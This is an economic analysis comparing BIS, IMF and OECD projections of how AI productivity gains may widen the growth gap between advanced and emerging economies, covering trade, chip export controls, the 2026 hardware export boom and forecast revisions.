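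Gradual improvement would not explain the result either. If countries closed half of their readiness gap evenly over ten years, the gap would average 75% of its original size, and a 2-point lead would shrink only to about 1.5 points. To get below 1 point, the simulation must halve the readiness gaps at or near the start. The second scenario therefore describes emerging economies that are already much better prepared when the AI boom begins. Reforms that take a decade would narrow the growth gap less.

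### Which industries and workers gain

In the annex by Gambacorta and colleagues, long-run output rises in all 18 industries. Manufacturing and construction gain the most and education and administration the least, even though education is one of the industries most exposed to AI. When firms invest more, they order machines and buildings, which helps manufacturers and builders. Schools spend most of their money on wages, so they save little when equipment becomes cheaper. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where value added rose less in labour-intensive industries.

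Construction and health care gain workers, while mining and farming lose them. Most of the changes are no larger than about 2%. An industry can produce more with fewer people because demand rises proportionally less than its price falls. In the model by Burgert and colleagues, a 10% fall in the relative price of one industry's products raises the amount people buy by only about 9%, and firms are even less willing to substitute one input for another.

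The job results are a poor guide to countries where a large share of people work on farms, because the multi-country model uses American figures for employment by industry everywhere. It also uses the American split of each industry's value added between wages and capital, because the international tables do not include this split. The model takes each country's pattern of production and purchases from that country's own 2019 data.

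That second shortcut also affects the headline figure. If wages made up 50% of value added in emerging economies instead of 58%, investment would add more to their output, and their long-run gain would be 6.7% instead of 5.8%. The gap with advanced economies would fall from 2.5 points to 1.6. National wage data would therefore be one of the most useful additions to a rebuilt version, although they are hard to collect where many people are self-employed.

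### Larger and smaller productivity gains

The gap grows roughly in proportion to the assumed productivity gain. The table scales the BIS result, using 2 points as a minimum, and compares it with the readiness formula.

| TFP gain in the United States, per year | Gap scaled from the BIS figure | Gap from the readiness formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.2% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
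| 0.5% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 2.0% | 8.0 | 12.2 |

With Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07%, the gap would be too small to notice in a decade of GDP data. The 0.9% is probably a gain in labour productivity. The corresponding TFP gain is 0.6%, which gives a gap of 2.4 points by simple scaling.

At 2% a year, compounding makes the gap grow more than proportionally. Emerging economies' GDP would end up about 9% lower relative to advanced economies' GDP than without AI. If growth without AI were 4% a year in emerging economies and 1.5% in advanced ones, and the whole effect arrived within ten years, emerging economies' GDP would still rise 16% relative to that of advanced economies, instead of 27.5%. The simulation is less reliable for gains this large because Burgert and colleagues solve a linear approximation of their model.

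An independent study of Finland found somewhat smaller effects than the BIS benchmark. Kuusi (2025), in *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers*, also used a model of many industries to simulate the effects of generative AI over ten years. In the baseline scenarios, generative AI added less than 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, but greater automation could raise this to more than 1 point. The readiness formula gives the median advanced economy between 0.5 and 0.8 points a year over the same period, depending on how quickly firms invest.

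### Perfect foresight

In the simulation, households and firms know from the first quarter how much AI will raise productivity over the next ten years. This foresight mainly affects the path of the economy. In the 2024 model, people who expect to be richer spend more at once, so inflation rises immediately and investment takes time to pick up. If the gains come as a surprise, inflation falls at first. The long-run result from the formula above depends on the size of the productivity gain and the labour share, regardless of what people expected at the start.

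The assumption is therefore a small problem for the long-run gap but a larger one for the gap at year ten. In the July 2026 bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues say many firms are waiting and experimenting while unsure about regulation, costs and the reliability of AI. If that uncertainty lasted, they would invest later than the model predicts. Households worried about losing their jobs might also save more, whereas in the model they spend in advance.

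Foresight is probably least realistic for poorer countries. Burgert and colleagues set the share of households that can freely borrow and save at 99%, a simplification that lets them focus on the links between industries. In poorer countries, many families have no access to credit, so they can't spend income they expect to earn in 2035, even if they are sure of it. The model's economy is also closed, so firms can't borrow abroad to invest. The published code lets users change the share of households with access to credit and give people mistaken beliefs about the future, so it would be easy to test how much these two assumptions affect the first ten years.

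### Unchanged total employment

The simulation moves workers between industries but keeps their total number constant, so nobody loses a job to AI and fails to find another. The total stays constant largely because of how households in the BIS's multi-country model choose their hours. Higher wages make an extra hour of work more rewarding, but higher income makes people want more free time, and in the long run the two effects roughly cancel.

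If AI did reduce employment, the effect on the gap would depend on where it happened. With fewer workers, firms would eventually also need less capital, so a permanent 1% fall in employment would lower GDP by about 1%. Aldasoro and colleagues report that unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries with high readiness scores and stayed flat in those with low scores. If AI caused all of that rise and the rise were permanent, it would reduce the readier countries' lead by roughly three-quarters of a percentage point. This is an upper limit, because unemployment also rises for other reasons, including high interest rates.

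Emerging economies could lose output even if total employment did not change. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a typical Latin American economy in which about half of the work is informal and firms import AI as a form of capital. The informal sector can grow or shrink in that model, whereas the BIS model has no informal sector. As an invented example, suppose AI pushed 2% of all workers out of formal jobs into informal ones where they produced a quarter as much. Output would fall by about 1.5%, which is equal to most of the projected gap. Such a shift could start with employers like call centres in India and the Philippines, where the February bulletin reports early job losses.

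Even without informal work, the results depend on how easily workers change industries. Burgert and colleagues give two values for the parameter that sets this, 5 in their list and 2 in the text, and a higher value means workers move more readily. Anyone rebuilding the simulation should check which value the code uses and run the simulation with both.

### Readiness fixed for ten years

The first scenario holds every country's readiness gap at its 2023 level. The result is quite sensitive to this assumption. In the readiness formula, each 0.01 added to an emerging economy's initial AIPI score raises its long-run GDP by about 0.12%, so an average improvement of 0.05 relative to advanced economies would cut the GDP gap by 0.6 points. Hernández de Cos thinks India could close its readiness gap by building on its existing digital public infrastructure.

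Current AI use suggests the opposite. The Global South now uses AI at 56% of the North's rate. If emerging economies stayed at that level relative to advanced economies for the whole decade, and productivity gains followed AI use instead of the AIPI, the long-run gap would be 3.7 points.

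## Adding trade and access to AI technology

The BIS simulation seems to treat each country as a closed economy with full access to AI. Projections from the IMF and the OECD link countries through trade, and the IMF's also models what happens if poorer countries can't get enough chips, models and data. In both projections, countries that use little AI still get some of its benefits through trade, but less than they would get by using AI themselves. The IMF model gives a gap of about 2 points between rich and other economies when scaled to the BIS's productivity gain. The OECD projection shows much larger differences between countries.

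### The IMF's three drivers

In the IMF paper, Cerutti and colleagues assume that a region's productivity gain depends on exposure (its share of workers in highly exposed jobs), preparedness (its average AIPI score) and access, which means being able to get the chips, data centres and data that AI needs. They start from a benchmark gain for one country, $b$, and scale it for each region $i$:

$$\text{TFP gain}_i=\text{TFP gain}_b\times\frac{R_i\,X_i}{R_b\,X_b}\times A_i$$

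Here $R$ is preparedness, $X$ is exposure and $A$ is access, which equals 1 when nothing restricts it. AI raises American TFP over ten years by 4.3% in the high scenario and 1.5% in the low scenario. The high figure, about 0.4% a year, is similar to what the information technology sector added to American TFP growth from 1995 to 2006, according to Cerutti and colleagues.

Emerging Asia, which in this model also includes Central Asia and Russia, has a preparedness score of 0.50 and about 37% of its work in exposed jobs, compared with 0.77 and 66% in the United States. The formula therefore gives emerging Asia 36% of the American gain, or about 1.5% over ten years in the high scenario. Lower exposure accounts for slightly more of the shortfall than lower preparedness. If the region's schools, networks and laws matched the American level of preparedness, it would still get only 55% of the American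 gain.

Each region has three sectors, and the most exposed sector gets the largest productivity gain. The "AI-intensive" sector includes finance, telecommunications, IT, professional services, pharmaceuticals and computers. It makes up 16% of American GDP but only 9 to 11% in the two groups of emerging economies outside China. The tradable sector covers farming, mining, transport and most manufacturing, and the non-tradable sector covers construction, retail, education and health care.

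Cerutti and colleagues put these gains into the IMF's main model of the world economy, in which firms invest, central banks set interest rates and regions trade with each other. Firms in the AI-intensive sector also buy inputs from the same sector abroad, so a productivity gain in American software can lower costs for a bank in Brazil.

### What trade does in the IMF model

World GDP rises by nearly 4% over ten years in the high scenario and by 1.3% in the low one. The table shows the results for the main regions. The exposed shares and relative TFP gains are calculated from the paper's data, with sectors weighted by their share of GDP.

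| Region | AIPI score | Exposed share | TFP gain relative to US | GDP gain, high | GDP gain, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 66% | 100% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 55% | 79% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 58% | 78% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 41% | 52% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East, Africa | 0.50 | 42% | 41% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
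| Emerging Asia, Central Asia, Russia | 0.50 | 37% | 36% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 39% | 27% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The figures in the table match the paper's results section, but its introduction gives the American gains as 5.6% and 1.9%. A later summary by Cerutti and colleagues also uses the table's 5.4%. Either way, the American gain is about twice that of low-income countries.

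GDP gains differ much less across regions than productivity gains do. Emerging Asia's rise in TFP is 36% of the American rise, but its rise in GDP is 56% of the American rise. Part of its GDP gain must therefore come from something other than its own productivity, most likely cheaper imports and stronger demand for its exports.

The limited-access scenario gives a rough idea of how large that part is. Cerutti and colleagues halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and all emerging economies except China by setting their access at 0.5. These countries' GDP gains fall by about 1 percentage point on average, and the American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries. If halving a region's own productivity gain lowers its GDP gain by 1 point, the full productivity gain adds about 2 points. Emerging Asia's total GDP gain is 3 points, so about 1 point comes from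 abroad.

Weighted by GDP, the high scenario gives advanced economies a lead of 1.6 points over emerging ones, or 1.8 if the second group includes all poorer countries. In the low scenario the lead is 0.5 to 0.6 points. Scaling the high scenario up to the BIS assumption of 0.5% a year makes the lead about 2 points. (This is approximate. The productivity gains in the table imply a world average of 3%, and the paper reports 2.4%, so Cerutti and colleagues must have weighted or timed them differently.)

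The IMF figure is close to the BIS one because two differences between the methods offset each other. Emerging economies have about 70% of the advanced economies' readiness, so a formula based on readiness alone gives them about 70% of the advanced economies' gain. The IMF also accounts for differences in the jobs people do, which lowers emerging economies' productivity gain to 52% of that in advanced economies. The rest of the IMF model, including trade, raises their GDP gain to 67% of the advanced economies' gain.

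In the enhanced-preparedness scenario, each group of emerging and low-income countries rises to the level of its best-prepared member. Emerging Asia's score goes from 0.50 to 0.63, which is Malaysia's score. Under the formula, this increases the region's productivity gain by 26%, which would add about half a point to GDP. The region would still be almost 2 points behind the United States, because better preparation does not change the work people do.

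### Why rich countries' currencies could weaken

When a country becomes more productive, economists usually expect its currency to rise in real terms, meaning that its prices rise relative to prices abroad. This is called the Balassa-Samuelson effect, and it happens because productivity has historically grown fastest in goods that countries trade, such as cars. Carmakers then pay higher wages, and barbers and schools have to match those wages even though they have not become more productive, so they raise their prices.

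Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to do the reverse in rich countries. If AI makes education and health care cheaper to provide, their prices fall relative to those of traded goods. Wages rise across the economy, so exporters need a weaker currency to stay competitive. In the model, the dollar falls modestly, with the largest declines against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries, and the current accounts of advanced economies improve.

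The direction is plausible, but the paper's exposure data give this explanation little support. In the United States, 67% of non-tradable work is exposed to AI, compared with 64% in the other two sectors combined, so the relative price of services should hardly move. In emerging Asia the gap is wider, at 41% and 31%, so by the same logic emerging Asian currencies should weaken more than the dollar.

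Falling American export prices are a more likely cause. The model treats goods from different regions as imperfect substitutes, so a country that produces more has to cut its prices to sell the extra output. It assumes that buyers of AI-intensive goods and services respond very weakly to price, so selling 1% more takes a price cut of about 1.7%.

If the dollar falls, emerging economies will buy more with what they earn, and the gap in incomes measured at market exchange rates will widen by less than the gap in real GDP. But their exporters will find it harder to compete.

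### Forecasting who will use AI

The OECD paper *AI meets trade* replaces readiness with a forecast of how many firms will use AI. For each industry it applies a version of the aggregation rule, multiplying the gain per task by the share of tasks exposed to AI and the rise in adoption. The gain per task is 30%, an average from experiments. If AI can help with half of an industry's tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, TFP goes up by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6%, over the decade. If it can help with a third of tasks and adoption rises by 5 points, the gain is only 0.5%.

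Adoption here means intensive use of AI in a firm's core business, which is much rarer than occasional use. On average across OECD countries, about 4% of firms used AI this way in 2024, ranging from 0.2% in Mexico to 7% in Ireland. The OECD team assumes that adoption in every country will follow the same S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a plateau. AI spreads as fast as computers and the internet did in the central scenario, as electricity did in the slow scenario, and as mobile phones did in the fast one.

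Countries that start late are still adopting AI slowly when adoption speeds up in the leading countries. By 2034, projected adoption is 30% to 60% in leading countries such as the United States, Korea and Ireland, depending on the scenario, but 2% to 10% in countries such as Mexico and Colombia. The gap would narrow later as adoption levelled off in the leading countries, so late adopters look worse over ten years than they would over a longer period.

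In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person in OECD countries. The range is 0.03 to 0.4 points with slow adoption and 0.2 to 1.2 with fast adoption. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom, and the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top. Adoption matters more than industry mix. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, AI would add about 0.7 points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries that gain least, instead of 0.1.

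The adoption figures for most emerging economies are estimates, because comparable surveys exist mainly for Europe, the United States, Canada, Israel and Turkey. For most other countries, including all those in Latin America, the team predicted adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and innovation, which are also three of the four parts of the AIPI. The OECD projection therefore depends on readiness more than it appears to.

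The estimates are least reliable for India and China, the two largest emerging economies. The predicted adoption rate for India was 0.04% of firms, but in several informal surveys, adoption in India and China was about 50% above the American level. The OECD team ran both a low and a high version and mostly discusses the high one, in which 9.3% of Indian and Chinese firms already use AI intensively. In that version, China and India gain between 0.4 and 1 percentage point a year across the scenarios, about as much as the United States, while Indonesia and South Africa gain 0.05 to 0.25. The World Bank's figure for formal firms in India, about half the American rate, suggests that the true rate is somewhere in between. Because China and India produce so much of the emerging world's output, the choice of adoption rate for them could determine whether emerging economies as a group fall behind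 at all.

### When cheap imports make up for weak adoption

The OECD team enters the industry gains into a trade model of 76 countries and 45 industries, based on who bought what from whom in 2019. The model divides each country's income gain into a domestic part, a foreign part from cheaper imports, and an "allocation effect", which is what the country gains or loses as buyers switch between suppliers.

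The foreign part of the gain adds 3 to 4 percentage points over the decade in Luxembourg and Ireland, which trade heavily and import many AI-intensive services. It adds 1 to 1.5 points in Greece, Latvia, Mexico and Colombia. It accounts for up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern Europe, and more than half in some Latin American countries.

Countries cannot "free ride" on foreign adoption of AI, according to *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD. They ran the model once for each country, assuming that it adopted no AI while all the others did. The median OECD country gained just 0.03 points a year, or 0.3 points over the decade. Its imports still got cheaper, but its competitors' prices fell too, and its own firms lost sales at home and abroad.

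How much a country loses depends on what it sells. Britain, which exports financial services, and Israel, which exports IT services, lose about 0.2 points a year because they become less competitive. Exporters of oil and minerals such as Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia also lose heavily, because buyers can easily switch suppliers. Ireland faces the same competition but imports so much that it still gains 0.14 points a year without any AI of its own.

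Imports can therefore make up for weak AI adoption when a country buys many AI-intensive services from leading adopters and exports products that are hard to replace and that AI does not make much cheaper elsewhere. A country that makes specialised machinery and buys foreign software and financial services would do well. Many emerging economies meet only half of this description because they export manufactured goods with low exposure to AI but import few AI-intensive services.

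The IMF results imply a larger benefit from abroad, about 1 point over the decade for emerging Asia. Part of the difference probably comes from how readily buyers switch suppliers, though the countries and scenarios also differ. In the IMF model, buyers don't switch readily, especially for AI-intensive products, so a country that falls behind keeps most of its customers. This assumption would be worth testing first if trade were added to the BIS projection.

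Trade could also help firms learn from their foreign suppliers how to use AI. This effect made little difference when the OECD team based its strength on how ideas spread through patents. When the team made it six times as strong, Mexico's gain tripled and those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia rose by 40 to 90%. But the team chose that strength to make adoption in these four countries grow as fast as in the slowest EU countries, so the result shows how much they would gain if they learned fast and is not evidence that they will.

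The OECD model leaves out any effect of AI on trade costs, for example through better translation. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), a World Trade Organization (WTO) staff paper, includes this effect and varies how far less-prepared economies catch up. According to eTrade for all, a similar exercise in the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* found that AI could raise world trade by 34 to 37% and world GDP by 12 to 13% by 2040. The narrow ranges suggest that catching up affects how countries share the gains much more than it affects the world total.

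### Comparing the three projections

| | BIS: Gambacorta and colleagues | IMF: Cerutti and colleagues | OECD: *AI meets trade* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of differences | Industry mix, readiness | Jobs, readiness, access | Exposed tasks, adoption by firms |
| Annual TFP gain | 0.5% in the US | 0.4% or 0.15% in the US | Up to about 0.6%, central scenario |
| Countries | 23 advanced, 47 emerging and developing | World, in 8 regions | OECD and G20 |
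| Trade between countries | Probably none | Yes | Yes |
| Horizon | Ten-year productivity gain, output shown for 20 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Outcome | Real GDP | Real GDP | Real income per person |
| Gap | More than 2 points, or less than 1 if readiness gaps halve | 1.6 to 1.8 points, or 0.5 to 0.6 | About 9 points between the highest and lowest OECD countries |

Much of the spread in the last row comes from definitions. The OECD reports annual growth, so a difference of 0.85 points a year has to be added up over ten years to be comparable with the others. It also compares individual countries, whereas the BIS and IMF compare averages. The IMF weights countries by GDP, which makes China half of the emerging group, while the BIS seems to count every country equally. The IMF also counts Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong as advanced.

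Real income can also differ from GDP. If a country's exports are worth 20% of its GDP and their price falls by 5% relative to the price of its imports, its real income falls by about 1% relative to its GDP. This effect matters for countries that export a lot, but it is far too small to explain a gap of 9 points.

Comparing the same two countries removes most of these differences. For the United States and Mexico, the readiness formula used to approximate the BIS result gives a long-run gap of 2.8 points, because Mexico's AIPI score of 0.53 is more than two-thirds of the US score. In the IMF's high scenario, the gap between the United States and Mexico's region is 2.2 points. The OECD's central scenario gives a gap of close to 9 points, or about 7 after scaling to the BIS's productivity gain.

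That difference is real, and it comes from adoption. Mexico is moderately well prepared according to the AIPI, but in the OECD forecast almost none of its firms will use AI intensively by 2034. The OECD figure is probably too pessimistic, since it extrapolates from an estimated 0.2% of firms, and small errors in such a low starting point become large ones as adoption grows. But it shows how much the BIS result depends on assuming that a country with two-thirds of the readiness gets two-thirds of the benefit.

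### How much access could matter

The BIS projection has no separate term for access, so it implicitly assumes that every country has as much access to AI as it can use. Halving emerging economies' productivity gains in the readiness formula, as the IMF does for most of them, would widen the long-run gap from 2.5 points to 5.4. A 10% cut would widen it by about 0.6 points.

The IMF's figure of 0.5 is not based on data about chips or computing power, and it is probably too pessimistic for countries that mainly want to use AI. Few countries can make or buy the huge numbers of advanced chips needed to train a leading model, but a firm can use one with an internet connection and a subscription. It can also run an open model, such as one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on its own or rented computers. Cerutti and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a reason to think that countries with little hardware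 could still catch up.

American export controls mostly restrict chips, and the rules changed several times in 2026. In January the government eased its licensing policy for some advanced chips bound for China, though according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), foreign-made chips would probably first face a 25% tariff when they entered the United States for testing. In May, officials confirmed that the licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China, as Crowell & Moring explain in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). (The "BIS" in that title is the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which has no connection with the bank in Basel.)

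A broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said it was meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence for chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China.

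These rules show why access needs a separate term from preparedness. Singapore has the world's highest AIPI score, and the IMF uses Malaysia's score as the target for emerging Asia, yet both now face tighter controls than many far less prepared countries. China is the main target of the controls, but the IMF's limited-access scenario leaves China's access at 1 on the grounds that it has its own chip industry and AI developers.

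Chips that need a licence can still be exported if one is granted, and the November rule exempts chips for users with headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can still build a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to Malaysian firms. In March 2026 the American government also invited companies to propose complete packages of American AI technology for export, which Fudan University (2026) describes as the second track of a policy that also tightens control over chips. These measures will probably make most emerging economies more dependent on American suppliers, and have less effect on how much AI they use.

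That dependence could still be expensive. If AI saves a firm $100 and the supplier charges $20, the firm keeps $80. If the supplier has few competitors and raises the price to $40, the firm keeps only $60, and if the supplier is foreign, the extra $20 leaves the country. Gambacorta and colleagues mention the concentration of the AI supply chain only in a footnote, as another reason countries' capacity and income will differ.

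Neither trade model captures this transfer well. The OECD team leaves out the production of AI and assumes that competition passes its benefits on to users. In the IMF model, firms in the AI-intensive sector charge 25% above cost at home, but the markup on imports is at most 5%, and nobody owns companies abroad. If foreign suppliers kept a tenth of emerging economies' gains, the long-run gap would widen by about 0.6 points, as much as it would with a 10% cut in access. Economies that make chips and servers are suppliers in this trade, so their incomes can rise with world demand for AI even if their own firms use little of it.

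## Comparing the projection with the data since 2023

Countries that were better prepared for AI in 2023 have since had faster growth in labour productivity and business investment, along with a larger rise in unemployment. These comparisons barely test the BIS projection, because nearly all the countries in them are rich. In emerging economies, the clearest effect of AI so far is a boom in hardware exports from a few countries, which has little to do with readiness or with using AI productively.

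### Productivity, investment and unemployment in readier countries

In the *Online annex* to the July 2026 bulletin, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues compare each country's 2023 AIPI score with the change in its labour productivity between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Productivity tended to grow faster in countries with higher scores. Their evidence is a line through 19 points on a graph, reported without a slope or margin of error, and they conclude only that some of AI's productivity effects may already be appearing.

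To compare business investment, Aldasoro and colleagues split 14 countries into two groups by AI readiness. Investment has grown faster in the readier group since late 2023, although the last part of the line on their graph is a projection based on OECD forecasts. They write in the graph's heading that preparedness "raises business investment", but a comparison of two small groups can't show that preparedness is the cause. With about seven countries in each group, one country whose investment grew by an extra 14% would raise its group's average by two points.

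Total investment was also a larger share of GDP in readier countries. Aldasoro and colleagues take this as a sign that firms' spending has not come at the expense of housing or public works. The comparison covers 32 economies, eight of them emerging. All the data come from after the third quarter of 2023, so readier countries may already have been investing more before the AI boom began.

Some of the investment is clearly for AI. Spending on data centres and factories for IT equipment has reached 0.8% of GDP in the United States. The bulletin gives a figure of over 1% for Australia, but that covers all capital spending by information, media and telecommunications companies, so part of it may be unrelated to AI. The location of a data centre is also a poor guide to where productivity will rise, because one in Virginia can serve a bank in Brazil.

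Unemployment also rose in readier countries, by the 0.75 points mentioned earlier, while it stayed flat in less ready ones. In the United States, employment in the industries most exposed to AI grew about 0.8 points less than in the least exposed over the two years to the third quarter of 2025. Exposure here means the share of an industry's workers who are data scientists, which differs from the measure used in the projection. Industries with many data scientists, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic and had reasons other than AI to slow hiring afterward.

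The unemployment and productivity results may be connected. If firms lay off their least productive workers, output per remaining worker rises even when total output doesn't. A productivity gain of this kind would add less to GDP than the BIS simulation implies, because the simulation holds employment constant.

### Why these patterns barely test the projection

Neither the productivity comparison nor the investment comparison includes an economy that the BIS now classifies as emerging. The productivity comparison covers eleven EU members plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Korea, Norway and the United States, and the investment comparison covers 14 countries, including Korea. Korea is the only country in either comparison that the BIS classified as emerging in its February bulletin, and the BIS classified it as advanced in its July bulletin.

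"Low readiness" in samples like these means low for a rich country. In another annex graph, on job vacancies, the low group consists of Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The median emerging economy scores 0.54 on the AIPI, below every country in the productivity comparison. A relationship seen across countries ranging from Portugal to the United States may not hold for India or Nepal.

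The projected effect would also be too small to see in such data. Under the readiness formula used earlier to approximate the simulation, a country with a score of 0.65 would gain 0.42% a year in TFP, against 0.50% for the United States. Over two years the difference is about 0.16 percentage points, or a little under 0.3 if all the extra investment arrived at once. The annex's graph has a scale from −1% to 3%, so either most of the variation between countries has other causes, or AI is already having a much larger effect than the BIS assumes.

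Countries with high readiness scores also differ from low-scoring ones in energy costs, government spending and exposure to the technology industry, and any of these could have affected productivity over the two years. A simple check would be to repeat the comparison for two years before ChatGPT's release. If productivity was already growing faster in the readier countries then, the later pattern would be weak evidence about AI.

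One result in the annex does bear on the model, but more on its timing than on the growth gap. Across 24 countries, private consumption tended to fall as a share of GDP where AI readiness was higher. This suggests that investment came first, whereas households in the simulation have perfect foresight and would have spent first. This is another reason to distrust the simulated path for the first few years.

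### Who gained from the hardware boom

Most of the countries that have gained from AI so far sell AI equipment. Aldasoro and colleagues report that export prices have risen faster than import prices in Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore. This raises their national income by more than their real GDP. The BIS projection covers only real GDP, so it would leave out this gain even if its model included trade.

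Price rises explain much of the boom in AI hardware trade. In its October 2026 outlook, the IMF attributed the growth of this net trade to "price effects rather than volumes", according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). FocusEconomics' *What is AI doing to East Asian trade?* points to larger volumes as well, since manufacturing output measured at constant prices has grown.

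Korea's chip exports reached $56.47 billion in October 2026, up 259% from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *South Korea's ICT exports to Chinese mainland, HK jump 213.1% in Oct* (2026), citing the Yonhap news agency. Chip factories take years to build, so higher volumes can explain only part of that increase. Taiwan's total exports rose by 58.9% over the same period, and two technology categories made up 83% of the total, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026).

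Korea's current account, approximately what the country earns abroad minus what it pays abroad, gives a rough idea of how much prices matter. Kim (2026) reports in *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향* ("IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%") that the IMF expected Korea's surplus to grow from 6.5% of GDP in 2025 to 18.8% in 2026. If larger export volumes alone produced the extra 12.3 points while real GDP grew by 3.3%, spending within Korea would have to fall by about 9% of GDP. Higher export prices are a far more likely explanation. Taiwan's surplus was forecast to grow only from 20% to 22% of GDP while its economy expanded by 10.7%, so volumes probably matter more there.

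Few people share directly in these gains. Five firms earned 43% of Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. In October, *IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%* (Jun, 2026) reported that the recovery had not broadly reached households. A month later, The Korea Times (2026), in *IMF raises Korea's 2026 growth forecast to 3.9% on chip boom*, reported the IMF's finding that growth was still spreading slowly beyond technology.

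Countries that import AI equipment lose purchasing power when its price rises. Aldasoro and colleagues report in their annex that the terms of trade weakened more between late 2023 and late 2025 in countries with better digital infrastructure. They attribute this partly to the cost of imported AI equipment. Only two of the 21 countries in their sample, Korea and Turkey, were on the BIS's old list of emerging economies, but a poorer country could also be affected. If, hypothetically, it imported AI equipment worth 1% of GDP and the price rose by 30%, it would lose purchasing power worth 0.3% of GDP, which is more than the projected growth gap for one year.

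Demand for the equipment is also concentrated in a few countries. According to IMF figures quoted by IANS, China and the United States accounted for more than 75% of net imports of AI computing hardware in 2025, while Taiwan and Korea supplied 62% of the net trade. UNCTAD's *AI-driven trade boom masks broader slowdown* shows that servers and similar machines produced about three-quarters of the growth in American goods imports that year. A cut in spending by a few American companies would therefore hurt several Asian economies at once.

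Readiness does not explain who benefits. Malaysia's AIPI score is 0.63, about the same as China's, and Thailand scores lower. Both countries benefit because they already made electronics, while many better-prepared countries have no comparable industry.

### How growth forecasts for 2026 changed

The hardware boom surprised forecasters. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that growth in the four largest net exporters of AI equipment (Taiwan, Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) beat the IMF's estimates for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points at an annual rate. That is about 1.1% of a quarter's output. Growth in the rest of the world was 0.3 points below the estimates, according to an IMF passage in Webull's *Riding on AI boom*.

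The IMF then revised its full-year forecasts in very different ways. The table uses April and July figures from the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) and later press reports.

| Economy | Earlier forecast of growth in 2026 | Later forecast | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 1.9% (April) | 3.9% (November) | +2.0 |
| Brazil | 1.9% (April) | 2.4% (July) | +0.5 |
| China | 4.4% (April) | 4.5% (October) | +0.1 |
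| India | 6.5% (April) | 6.4% (July) | −0.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.7% (July) | −3.3% (October) | −5.0 |

Chips explain Korea's upgrade, higher energy prices explain India's small downgrade, and war in the Gulf explains Saudi Arabia's large one. In July the IMF lowered its growth forecast for Mexico to 1.2% because of a weak first quarter and a long review of the North American trade agreement. But Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that Mexico was among the hardware suppliers with upgrades in October.

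The war is the main reason these numbers are hard to interpret. IMF economist Petya Koeva Brooks said the war was affecting most countries while the AI boom was concentrated in a smaller group, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). Oil prices were expected to average about 41% more in 2026 than in 2025. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF cut its forecasts for roughly 47% of economies, and that the energy importers with the weakest links to the technology industry include many low-income countries. Those countries also tend to have low readiness scores, so in a simple comparison, damage from expensive oil would look like the effect of poor preparation for AI.

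Averages for the two groups could mislead in the same way. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) gives these IMF figures:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging and developing economies | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Advanced economies | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Lead of emerging economies, percentage points | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The lead of emerging economies shrinks by 0.9 points in 2026, more than four times the 0.2 points a year in the BIS projection. This is not strong support for the projection, because the IMF expects the whole loss to reverse in 2027 as oil and gas shipments resume, whereas the projected gap builds up steadily. By the readiness formula, three years of the projected productivity gain would have put advanced economies only about 0.4 points ahead of emerging ones.

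### Outsourcing jobs in India and the Philippines

AI could hurt emerging economies most directly in outsourcing, because companies in rich countries can use it to do work they now buy from abroad. India and the Philippines built large outsourcing industries on low wages and many English speakers, and Capital Economics considers both at risk, according to Manila Bulletin. That judgement is about what might happen and does not include an estimate of jobs already lost.

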